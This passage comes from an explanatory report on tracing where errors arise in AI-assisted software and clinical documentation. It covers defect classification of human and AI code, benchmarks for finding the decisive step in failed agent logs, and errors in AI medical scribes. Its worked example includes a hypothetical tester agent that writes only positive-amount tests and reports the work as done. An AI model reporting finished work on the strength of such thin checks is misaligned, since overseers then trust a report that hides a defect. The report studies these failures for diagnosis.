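Customers found 5 of the 12 request errors (42%) but only 4 of the 28 coding errors (14%). More than half of the errors customers found came from requests, although requests produced only 30% of all errors. If the shop looked only at complaints, it would conclude that requests were the main source of errors. The matrix shows that coding produces more errors, but the checks catch a smaller share of request errors. The matrix leaves out errors that an agent made and repaired before any commit, so it probably undercounts coding errors.

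The refund bug belongs in both rows because the request didn't mention refunds, and the agent wrote the function without allowing for the way the shop stores them. If the shop enters the bug twice, the table has 42 entries for 41 errors. Counting it as half an error in each row keeps the total right but obscures that better work at either step would probably have prevented the bug.

To compare the agent with people, the shop would have to split every cell by author. The four coding errors that customers found might then be three by the agent and one by a person, which is too few to support a conclusion.

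### Defect types when the author is known

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) avoided the problem of identifying authors by using code that AI models had written on request. They started with 507,044 Python and Java functions that people had written for 16,928 open-source projects, each with a short description by its programmer. For every description, they collected a version from each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

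*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562. For C, it used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In both studies, the researchers ran programs that check code without executing it and assigned each of the checkers' rules to an ODC type. They kept six types and left out documentation and build/package/merge, which don't apply to isolated functions. Type was the only ODC attribute they used.

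The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning and the most common type of warning.

| Language | People | OpenAI's model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55.5%, interface | 38.7%, assignment | 61.0%, assignment | 62.5%, assignment |
| Java | 34.3%, algorithm | 35.3%, no clear leader | 69.9%, function/class/object | 27.2%, no clear leader |
| C | 45.9%, interface | 42.4%, interface | 49.3%, interface and function/class/object | 46.0%, interface |

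"Function/class/object" is a later name for the function type, and here it mostly covers how the code is organized.

Human-written Python code has more interface defects than AI-written code almost entirely because of one rule, which forbids using a class's internal members from outside the class. This rule accounts for 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings in the human-written Python code. Cotroneo and colleagues explain that programmers on mature projects often break it on purpose. The study's design may be a bigger reason. If the researchers cut a function out of its class before checking it, the checker would treat normal use of the class's own members as use from outside.

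The clearest sign of AI authorship is a parameter that the function accepts but never uses. In C, unused parameters account for 7.8% of warnings in human-written code, 11.8% in code from gpt-oss, 22.1% from Qwen and 31.5% from DeepSeek. But Improta and colleagues classify an unused parameter as an assignment defect in Python and as a function/class/object defect in C. The same defect therefore changes type with the language, which undermines the main reason for using a common scheme.

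Some of these warnings probably also come from the prompts. DeepSeek and Qwen received the description and the first line of the human function, which lists its parameters. If the description didn't explain what a parameter was for, the model had to include it anyway, with no good way to use it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python versions were generated from the descriptions, and it left far fewer parameters unused (32,992, against 111,703 for DeepSeek and 213,264 for Qwen). So even when it is certain who wrote every line, whoever wrote the instructions may be partly at fault.

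In Improta and colleagues' totals, the three models triggered on average 16% fewer warnings than people in Python, 13% fewer in Java and 5% more in C. These figures don't support their conclusion that the volume of defects is comparable between people and AI in C but substantially higher for AI in Python and Java. The models' functions were also only about half as long as people's, which gives a checker less code to flag.

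These models are old, and a newer one behaved differently. Improta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, write 600 functions for tasks on which at least two of the earlier models had triggered several warnings. Claude's functions triggered 933 warnings and the human versions triggered 947, with a similar mix of types. However, a separate security checker flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The human versions are public code that Claude may have seen in training, which could explain some of the similarity.

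A bigger limitation is that all of these defects are warnings, not errors that somebody met while using the software. Chillarege and colleagues designed ODC to give developers feedback on real projects, where somebody has found each defect and decided how to repair it. A checker's rule, by contrast, always has the same type. For example, a function with too many branches counts as an algorithm defect even if it always computes the right answer. The refund bug would probably trigger no warning, because a checker has no information about how much a refund should be. The two studies are good evidence that earlier models had different coding habits from people, but weak evidence about which kinds of errors reach customers.

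### Engineers who record the origin themselves

*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Garousi, 2026) studies real defects and gives an origin for each. Garousi, who worked as a consultant with a software company that builds systems for government, finance and healthcare, randomly sampled 374 defects that the company had repaired from 2024 to 2026. Each had a written root cause and a description of the fix.

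For 253 of the 374 errors (68%), the engineer who made the repair had chosen the origin from a drop-down list, which took a few minutes. The other 121 were older than the list, so a language model inferred their origins from the written descriptions, and people then reviewed its answers.

The list has 18 origins, a much finer division than the usual phases. The added detail was useful for coding, which accounts for 68% of all origins. A single coding category would have hidden that 179 of the 265 coding errors were in the server and database code and 86 in the part that users see. Design, including the analysis of requirements, accounts for 26 errors. The list also covers incorrect starting data, faulty tests, and changes to stored data that went wrong.

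Fifteen defects had more than one origin, so Garousi reports 389 origins for 374 defects. In one, the company's software calculated payrolls incorrectly because the database code had a fault and someone had separately entered the same data twice. Garousi counts such a defect once under each origin, as the shop would if it entered the refund bug in both rows of its matrix. He warns that a safeguard against only one of the faults may not prevent the defect.

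The engineers then received private feedback on the kind of error that recurred most in their own work. Among 19 developers, defects per completed task fell from 0.42 in the three months before to 0.34 in the three months after. The kinds of error targeted by the feedback fell from 0.22 to 0.14, which accounts for the whole decline. The classification and feedback may not have caused this decline, because the feedback targeted each person's most frequent kind of error, and an unusually frequent kind of error tends to become less frequent even if nobody does anything about it. The company also changed its reviews at the same time, and Garousi calls the association tentative.

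AI does not appear in any of the 18 origins. Garousi defines an origin as the human error that led to the defect, but the company's developers used Claude for coding from April 2025, and most of the sampled defects date from 2025 or later. If an agent wrote a faulty database query and a developer merged it, the defect could only be classified as a database coding error and would be counted as a person's mistake.

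### How often raters agree

A classification is only useful if two people would give the same error the same label. Garousi tested this by having a senior manager, who hadn't helped design the categories, classify 55 of the defects without seeing the original labels. The manager chose the same origin in 80% of cases (95% confidence interval 68% to 88%) and the same type of failure in 85%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

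kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For origins, kappa was 0.76, which researchers usually call "substantial". With an observed agreement of 80%, this implies a chance agreement of about 17%, since (0.80 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) is 0.76. Most disagreements were between neighboring categories, such as server code and database code, so the raters would probably have agreed more often on broader categories.

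The test also casts doubt on the origins that the language model inferred, all 121 of which the reviewers judged correct. If two informed people agree on only about four in five, it is more likely that the reviewers accepted any plausible suggestion than that the model never erred. Garousi treats the blind test as the main evidence of reliability for a similar reason, because the other reviewers could see the existing labels. A company that wants to know how well a model classifies errors should have people classify them before seeing the model's answers, then compare the two.

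Neither of the two comparisons of human and AI code gives such a figure. In the first, two of the researchers sorted the checkers' rules independently, and in the second, two reviewed the work of a third. Both teams settled disagreements by discussion but didn't report how many there were.

Garousi's 80% agreement is about where in the work an error arose, not whether a person or an AI made it. Raters could agree more often on who made the error if the company keeps good logs, or much less often if they have to guess from the code.

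### Origins peculiar to AI-assisted work

People had adapted ODC to new fields before AI agents existed. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification*, for example, describes a version for mobile robots, whose designers kept repeating mistakes that earlier teams had fixed and forgotten. An extension for AI-assisted work could start with four candidates.

| Candidate origin | Example from the shop | Conventional category |
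|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | The request doesn't mention refunds | Requirements |
| Missing context | The agent never sees how the shop stores refunds | Design or coding |
| Invented interface | The agent calls a function that the payment library doesn't have | Coding |
| Uncritical acceptance | The reviewer approves the change without asking about returns | Review |

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, gives some support to this list. It found that prompt design, task specification and developer expertise all influence code quality, and it lists invented interfaces and reliance on AI output without enough checking among the commonly reported problems. But evidence that a factor affects average quality doesn't show that a rater can attribute a particular bug to it.

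Other researchers have sorted AI bugs by what is wrong with the code. Improta and colleagues describe one such taxonomy, by Tambon and colleagues, with categories such as misinterpretations, missing corner cases and references to objects that don't exist. The refund bug is clearly a missing corner case, but that label doesn't tell us whether the request should have covered the case or the agent should have found it.

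The four candidate categories also have problems. Uncritical acceptance explains why a reviewer failed to catch an error already in the work, so it belongs under phase of detection, not origin. An unclear prompt is an unclear requirement, and a separate category would split one problem according to whether a person or an agent read the request. Missing context is hard to assign without the session transcript, because the developer may have failed to supply the file or the agent may have failed to open it. Only the invented interface seems to need a new label, though programmers make a similar error when they misremember a function's name.

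### The case for and against an "AI" category

The best reason to record AI involvement is that the remedy depends on it. If an agent keeps writing parameters it doesn't use, the team can change its instructions or switch models, while a developer with the same habit needs feedback or training. Without a place to record the difference, AI errors are counted among people's coding errors, as they would be on Garousi's list. Recording it also takes little extra work, since the engineer who makes the repair already fills in a form.

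An argument against adding "AI" to a list of phases is that the categories would overlap, because "AI" is a kind of author and not a phase of work. An error made by an AI would belong under both "AI" and the phase in which it was made.

| | Agent wrote the faulty part | Person wrote the faulty part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error entered in the request | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Error entered in coding | 25 | 50 | 75 |

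If the list of origins includes "AI", an engineer who sees that an agent wrote the code will tend to choose it. The shop then counts 40 AI errors, 50 coding errors and only 10 request errors. The 40 AI errors include 15 request errors that surfaced in the agent's code, so the shop may replace the agent when it should improve its requests.

Recording the author as a separate attribute avoids this, in keeping with ODC's design, because each error then has both a phase and an author. The answers may still be unreliable. An engineer who repairs a bug in week 6 may not know who wrote the line in week 0, and if she wrote it herself with an agent's help, it is more comfortable to answer "AI".

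The attribute could also become outdated. The studies of older models found a distinctive mix of defect types, but Claude Opus 4.8's mix was close to people's. If that holds for real projects, an error's type will soon be of little help in identifying its author, and an "AI" label will group together models with very different error patterns. Recording the model and its version would help, although the Linux maintainers' experience suggests that people resist even simpler disclosures.

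The author attribute seems worth having if a provenance record fills it in, "unknown" is an allowed value, and nobody treats it as the cause of the error. The engineer's judgment is more useful for the phase, because she has just seen what was wrong. The shop could have a second person classify about 50 errors blind and calculate kappa separately for phase and author. If the raters agree on the phase but not on the author, the shop can still use the matrix to decide which check to strengthen.

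## Experiments on finding the decisive mistake in an agent's log

If an agent's log survives, an investigator can see every step the agent took but still has to work out which one caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Given the full log of a failed run, a person or model must identify the step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took that step.

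Suppose a team of three agents had built the shop's fee function.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Lists the files to read, but not the one that handles refunds |
| 2 | Coder | Writes the fee function without an exception for negative amounts |
| 3 | Tester | Writes tests that use only positive amounts |
| 4 | Tester | Runs the tests, which pass, and reports that the work is done |

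Correcting any of the first three steps would probably have prevented the refund bug. The usual rule is to pick the earliest such step, which makes the planner's step 1 the decisive mistake, although the coder wrote the faulty line.

### How people label a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, recording failed attempts to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. This is the but-for test applied to one step. Several mistakes in a log may pass the test, so they choose the earliest. This gives each log a single answer, and later mistakes often follow from earlier ones.

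The labels are less rigorous than the definition. Three experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, but nobody reran the agents to check. Their guideline was also to first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps. In the fee example, an expert who thought the coder's omission was the most serious mistake would choose step 2, while the formal definition gives step 1.

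The experts spent 84 hours in total on the labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these until everyone agreed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that also required unanimous agreement. The final labels in such benchmarks don't show how much the experts disagreed at first.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) preserves experts' disagreement about which steps caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an expert who expects agents to search the web first will find a mistake earlier than one who accepts starting with code. The researchers conclude that models only seem bad at the task because benchmarks with one right answer reject other reasonable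 ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also sampled the models several times, which gives each model more chances to match one of the experts.

### Reading the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find the decisive mistake. The model can read the whole log at once. It can go through the log step by step and stop at the first mistake it finds. Or it can decide which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

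The table averages their results over two kinds of system, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

People often quote two figures together, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, but they come from different methods. The best method for naming the agent, which has the model read the whole log, did worse than chance at naming the step. Reading the whole log helps the model compare the agents but makes it harder to pick out one step. On the longer logs, going step by step used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as reading the whole log.

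The whole-log method was more useful for narrowing the search. On the longer logs, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43.1% of the time. In one system, all three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so they may help a team decide which agent to improve even when they can't explain a particular failure.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best published accuracy at identifying the decisive step had reached 52% on the benchmark's short logs and 28% on its long ones. The original study's best results were 25.5% and 8.8%.

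Some of the progress comes from models trained for the task. AgenTracer has only 8 billion parameters but beat larger general models on Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes its training data as 2,500 failed runs, each with a labeled step. Expert labels are expensive, so *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a method that requires no labels beyond the fact that the runs failed.

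Published gains don't always replicate. When Naagarajan and Streif ran one method with its official code, it found the right step in 15.1% of the short logs, slightly less than the 15.9% they would have gotten by always guessing the first step.

### When the last step is usually the answer

Naagarajan and Streif also tested simple guesses on failed runs from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Always guessing the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time in three groups of runs. Many of these agents had given up and passed the customer to a person. No single action had made success impossible in those runs, so under the labeling rule the decisive mistake was the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end.

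One way to find real points of no return is to check after each step whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures by one small model (11.1%) contained a step after which the goal could no longer be reached. The share was 7.6% for 198 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

This test requires the mistake to be irreversible, so it is stricter than the one in Who&When, which requires only that a correction would have helped. The refund bug was reversible until the merge, because any of the three agents could still have added the guard. Code is easy to change until someone relies on it, so programming work will often have no "step that doomed the run".

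### Failed runs of coding agents

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every one against the log.

Half of the runs had made their decisive mistake by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16, and the median run went on for 27 steps. In one run, an agent's command to enter the project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and Git reported the problem only at step 23, which was 21 steps after the mistake.

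The two annotators agreed well (kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label), but both started from the same AI draft, which probably raised their agreement. Their labels are also judgments made in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if the agent never recovered, and acknowledge that this doesn't prove it couldn't have done so.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

A stronger test is to restore the files and data to their state just before a suspected mistake, change that one action, and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that only happened alongside it. Rerunning the agent this way can distinguish them because everything before the changed action stays the same.

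The agent might also succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each correction with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and then continues:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo

They ran each version five times. In the placebo runs, they replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a worthless diagnosis would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of failures.

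Thirteen models tried to diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed on the same five runs, perhaps because those runs combined several independent mistakes.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. The table shows some of the corrections the models proposed.

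| Correction | Successes after the correction | Successes after the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change a refund amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last correction made things worse. With the original refund in place, the agent wrote a new email and got it right three times out of five. The other two corrections helped, although they change different steps, so replay can show that a correction works without showing where the error began. Canale and Soulis make the same point about an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund are both valid repairs, but only step 5 is the origin under the earliest-mistake rule.

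Another way to get reliable labels is to plant the mistake. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed. The origin of each failure is therefore certain, but planted errors may be unlike the ones agents make on their own, and these runs can't show how two natural mistakes combine. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses combinations by rerunning steps many times and dividing the effect among them with the Shapley value, but the method has so far been tested only on artificial examples.

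### What limits replay

Agents don't behave the same way every time. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again, which left 78 of 124 clean failures, so we can learn little from their results about one-off errors.

The restored copy may also differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states that looked identical to the originals and continued each with a fixed script. Of the 24 continuations, 9 or 20 differed from the original run, depending on how often they made the tools fail at random. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every difference. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The differences never changed the final result, but the test used no language model, which might have reacted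 to them.

Each diagnosis in *ReplayRCA* can require ten continuations, or up to 620 for one model's 62 diagnoses. Canale and Soulis used small models as the agents and estimate that a leading model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Rerunning a task from the start doesn't require saved states, but it also takes a lot of computing power. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

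An investigator who reruns an agent from an earlier step may not be able to restore the original environment. An online shop can't unsend an email or restore a customer's mood, and its AI supplier may have replaced the model since. Even in a simulation, the log and the files have to match. If an investigator edits the log so that the agent seems to have read the refund code, but leaves the agent's faulty function on disk, she is testing a situation that could never have arisen.

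### The missing person

In Who&When, *ReplayRCA* and the Terminal-Bench study, only an agent's steps can be the decisive mistake. Under the Who&When guideline, the experts had to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, so a badly worded question would be blamed on whichever agent they picked. Zhao and colleagues sort the causes of failure into nine types, and none covers a requirement that the task's author left out. They would probably classify the refund bug as a "false premise", meaning an unverified assumption by the agent. This was their most common type, at 30.7%.

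Adding the person's request to the log as step 0 would create the opposite problem, because almost any failure could then be blamed on the person. The request always comes first, so the earliest-mistake rule would select it whenever clearer wording would have prevented the failure.

One remedy is to consider what the agent could have known. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its AI judge to prefer the first step at which the agent made the error despite having enough information to proceed correctly. Under that rule, the refund bug is attributed to the agent if it could have opened the refund code, and otherwise to the request.

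*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) classifies 678 instructions that a person gave Claude while it wrote a 21,000-line program. Two models from competing companies agreed on the categories with a kappa of 0.81. One category covers corrections of Claude's conduct, such as telling it to restore links it had dropped, and could help an investigator find where a person intervened. But the categories describe what each instruction asked for, not whether it caused an error.

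Leith also found that in 14.3% of the cases where Claude wrote code, it made a real error that its tests caught before any commit. Benchmarks made up of failed runs omit such errors when the run goes on to succeed.

Whether an agent corrects a mistake can also depend on who appears to have made it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models' rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A replay that moves a sentence from the agent's plan to the person's request may therefore change the outcome even if the wording stays the same.

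A replay could still include people. The shop could restore the project to week 0 and run the agent 20 times under each of four conditions. These results are invented:

| What changes | Runs that handle refunds correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 3 of 20 |
| The request mentions refunds | 19 of 20 |
| The agent opens the refund code | 17 of 20 |
| The reviewer asks about returns | 18 of 20 |

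Each change would fix most of the runs, so the shop would still need a rule for choosing the origin.

The reviewer's row is the least realistic. A script can insert her question, but it can't show how likely she was to ask it. Using a model to play her part would introduce another source of error. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the τ-bench customers, the AUC of one method for detecting failures from the text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

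## Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes and signed by clinicians

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. The note carries the clinician's name, but the patient and usually two kinds of software also contribute to it.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI scribes, describes how the tools usually work. A microphone captures the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript that separates the speakers. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing records. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's electronic record.

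Suppose a patient started on 50 mg a day of the steroid prednisone and now takes 15 mg, but her signed note lists her current dose as 50 mg. The error could have been introduced at any of five steps.

| Link | How the 50 could get in | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The patient gives her old dose, or the doctor reads it aloud from an old letter | The recording, compared with the current prescription |
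| Recording | She says "it was fifty, now it's this" and holds up the box | Video of the visit |
| Transcript | The software writes "fifty" for "fifteen" | The transcript, compared with the recording |
| Draft | The model reads "down from fifty to fifteen" and picks the wrong number | The draft, compared with the transcript |
| Edits | The draft says 15 and the doctor changes it to 50 | The signed note, compared with the draft |

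The signed note reads the same in all five cases. Signing puts every contribution under one name, as the squash merge did with the agent's draft and the developer's edit. An investigator needs the recording, the transcript, the first draft and a log of the edits to separate the contributions. With only the draft and the signed note, she could tell whether the doctor typed the wrong dose, but if the doctor didn't, she couldn't tell whether it came from the patient, the speech software or the model.

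Errors at two steps can also combine. If a patient mistakenly says "I think I'm on fifty" and the draft reads "takes prednisone 50 mg daily", the patient supplied the wrong number and the model left out her uncertainty.

### Errors that start before the transcript

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested how often a person's mistakes end up in the note. They scripted five consultations in which an interpreter between English and Spanish made 20 deliberate mistakes, 10 in interpreting the patient's words and 10 in interpreting the clinician's, and played the recordings to two scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other 12. These included 8 and 10, respectively, of the mistakes in interpreting the patient, and 3 and 2 of those in interpreting the clinician.

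One of the scripted mistakes shows how hard it can be to tell where an error came from. The clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter translated only the part about blood into Spanish, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools, apparently because the scribes matched the patient's answer to the clinician's full English question. Rabotin and colleagues counted cases like this as interpreter errors that the scribe passed on. If they hadn't, the two scribes' rates would have fallen from 55% to 45% and from 60% to 55%.

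In another case, the clinician prescribed Tylenol every 6 hours, but the interpreter told the patient every 4 hours. Both notes accurately recorded the clinician's instruction, so anyone who later investigated an overdose would find nothing wrong in them.

Rabotin and colleagues had the final notes but no transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had mistranscribed the Spanish or its model had discarded it in favor of the interpreter's English.

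Some information is never spoken. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that also receives video, tested on simulated medication histories. It left out only 10 of 2,160 items but recorded another 36 wrongly, including a prawn allergy that it entered as "no known allergies".

Speech recognition adds errors of its own. Researchers usually measure them with the word error rate:

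word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in a correct transcript

O'Kane and colleagues give a word error rate of around 6% for professional human transcribers. They also describe a test of ten speech recognition systems on orthodontic dictation, in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Two wrong words in a 500-word dictation add only 0.4 points to the word error rate, so a low average can hide a dangerous mistake. Speech recognition systems also perform worse with background noise and several speakers, often miss short replies such as "mm-hm", and make more errors for Black patients than for white patients.

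### What hospitals and vendors keep

Recordings don't last long. OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, uses the scribe built into Epic's records software, which deletes the audio one week after it produces the note (Meijer and de Jong, 2026, *Transforming Cardiology with AI*). Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group that uses Abridge's scribe, keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). If the patient on prednisone came back after six weeks, neither organization could check what she had said.

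O'Kane and colleagues found that retention varies by product and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* states that there are no established standards for audit trails of how software generates a note.

Some health systems keep the AI drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, had drafts and final notes from almost a year of use at the University of California, Irvine, but no audio of the visits. They could see every change clinicians made, but not why they made it or whether the final note was right.

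The argument for deletion is privacy, which matters to patients. O'Kane and colleagues report a study in which 81.6% of patients agreed to recording after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some said they would censor themselves. A hospital could compromise by keeping all four records for a small random sample of visits, with the patients' consent. This would show how often errors enter at each step, but it would rarely help trace an error in a particular note.

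### Physicians who rated their own drafts

The most detailed audit of drafts from real visits comes from UC Davis Health in California. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. The team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356, or 4.7% of the notes. The physicians scored the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

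| Kind of error | Drafts with it | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something said in the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

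Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error scored 4 or 5, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that the physician never gave. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error this serious before review. Hallucinations were less common than omissions, but physicians scored 22% of hallucinations as serious, compared with 11% of omissions.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because Taylor and colleagues give examples of errors with a score of 0 but appear to count drafts with that score as free of errors.

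The physicians also worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit and without a recording. To tell a hallucination from an accidental inclusion, they had to remember whether anyone had mentioned the item, which is easy to forget after a day of consultations. An omission is something the scribe left out that the physician would have written without the AI, so a symptom that the scribe missed and the physician forgot doesn't count.

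Harvey and colleagues used a similar method on a larger group in Hawaii. From December 2024 to February 2025, 79 clinicians produced more than 25,000 notes and rated 494 of them on five-point scales. For accuracy, 86.6% of the rated notes got a 4 or 5 and 4.7% got a 1 or 2. For thoroughness, 82.5% got a 4 or 5. These scores measure satisfaction more than error, since a note that scores 4 may still contain a wrong dose. Harvey and colleagues also say that self-auditing is prone to bias.

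### Reviewers with something to compare against

Reviewers who have a transcript can check a note without relying on anyone's memory. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four simulated consultations to six AI scribes. They compared the results with verbatim transcripts and physician-written notes.

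All six scribes left out information, and none was consistently free of errors. The reviewers rated three scribes' notes excellent and three good. Transcript quality was a poor predictor of note quality. Two scribes with good transcripts wrote excellent notes, and one with excellent transcripts wrote good notes. The language model evidently makes up for some flaws in the transcript and adds errors of its own. Two scribes often couldn't tell more than two speakers apart, so their notes attributed a third person's statements to the patient.

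Four clean recordings are an easy test, and they were public, so some scribes may have trained on them.

Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, tested note drafting separately from transcription by giving language models human-checked transcripts of simulated ward rounds. Three physicians compared each note with a list of facts from the transcript. On average, the notes omitted 15.5% of the facts, got 7.2% partly right and added unsupported statements equal in number to 2.6% of the facts.

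Their results also show that an omission can have more than one origin within the software. On one test case, rewriting the instructions cut a model's omissions from 31.6% to 18.0%, so whoever writes a scribe's instructions shares responsibility for what it leaves out. Across five cases, a newer version of the model omitted 9.3% of the facts, compared with 21.6% for the older one. The newer version also added more unsupported statements (3.9% vs. 1.3%), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

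Having a transcript didn't remove all doubt. The three physicians' first classifications agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58.

The largest comparison of products is in a 2026 report by Ontario's auditor general. It covers tests of all 20 scribes that the province had approved for purchase, using two simulated conversations. Nine scribes fabricated information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reports that most scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed in the conversation, and that some invented referrals for therapy or blood tests.

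These figures are the shares of products that made at least one mistake in testing, so the audit doesn't show that 45% of notes contain fabrications. The summaries also differ on omissions. C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, gives a figure of 30%, far below 17 out of 20, perhaps because it refers to a different kind of omission. The institute also notes that the findings apply to the tools in use up to summer 2025.

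### Plant care and no fun

Occasionally the form of an error shows whether a human or an AI made it. In the Amsterdam cardiology clinic, the AI scribe wrote *plantenzorg* (Dutch for "plant care") when someone said pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. For nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, it wrote "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"). Meijer and de Jong call these non-human errors and say that no human scribe would have written "plant care".

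Such errors also suggest which step failed. A phrase that sounds like the right one but makes no sense in context probably comes from speech recognition. One of the scribes Ha and colleagues tested changed "Colles fracture", a broken wrist, to "dog fracture". They class this as a loss of detail, but a likelier explanation is two successive mistakes, in which the speech software transcribed "Colles" as "collie's" and the model then replaced the breed with "dog".

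Spelling is a less reliable sign. Junior doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* had seen misspelled medications in AI-generated documents, so a misspelled drug name may not mean that a person typed it.

Errors that are obviously machine-made are probably rarer in signed notes than in drafts, because a doctor who sees "plant care" in a medication list will usually correct it. But Meijer and de Jong warn that clinicians can easily miss typical AI mistakes because they don't expect them.

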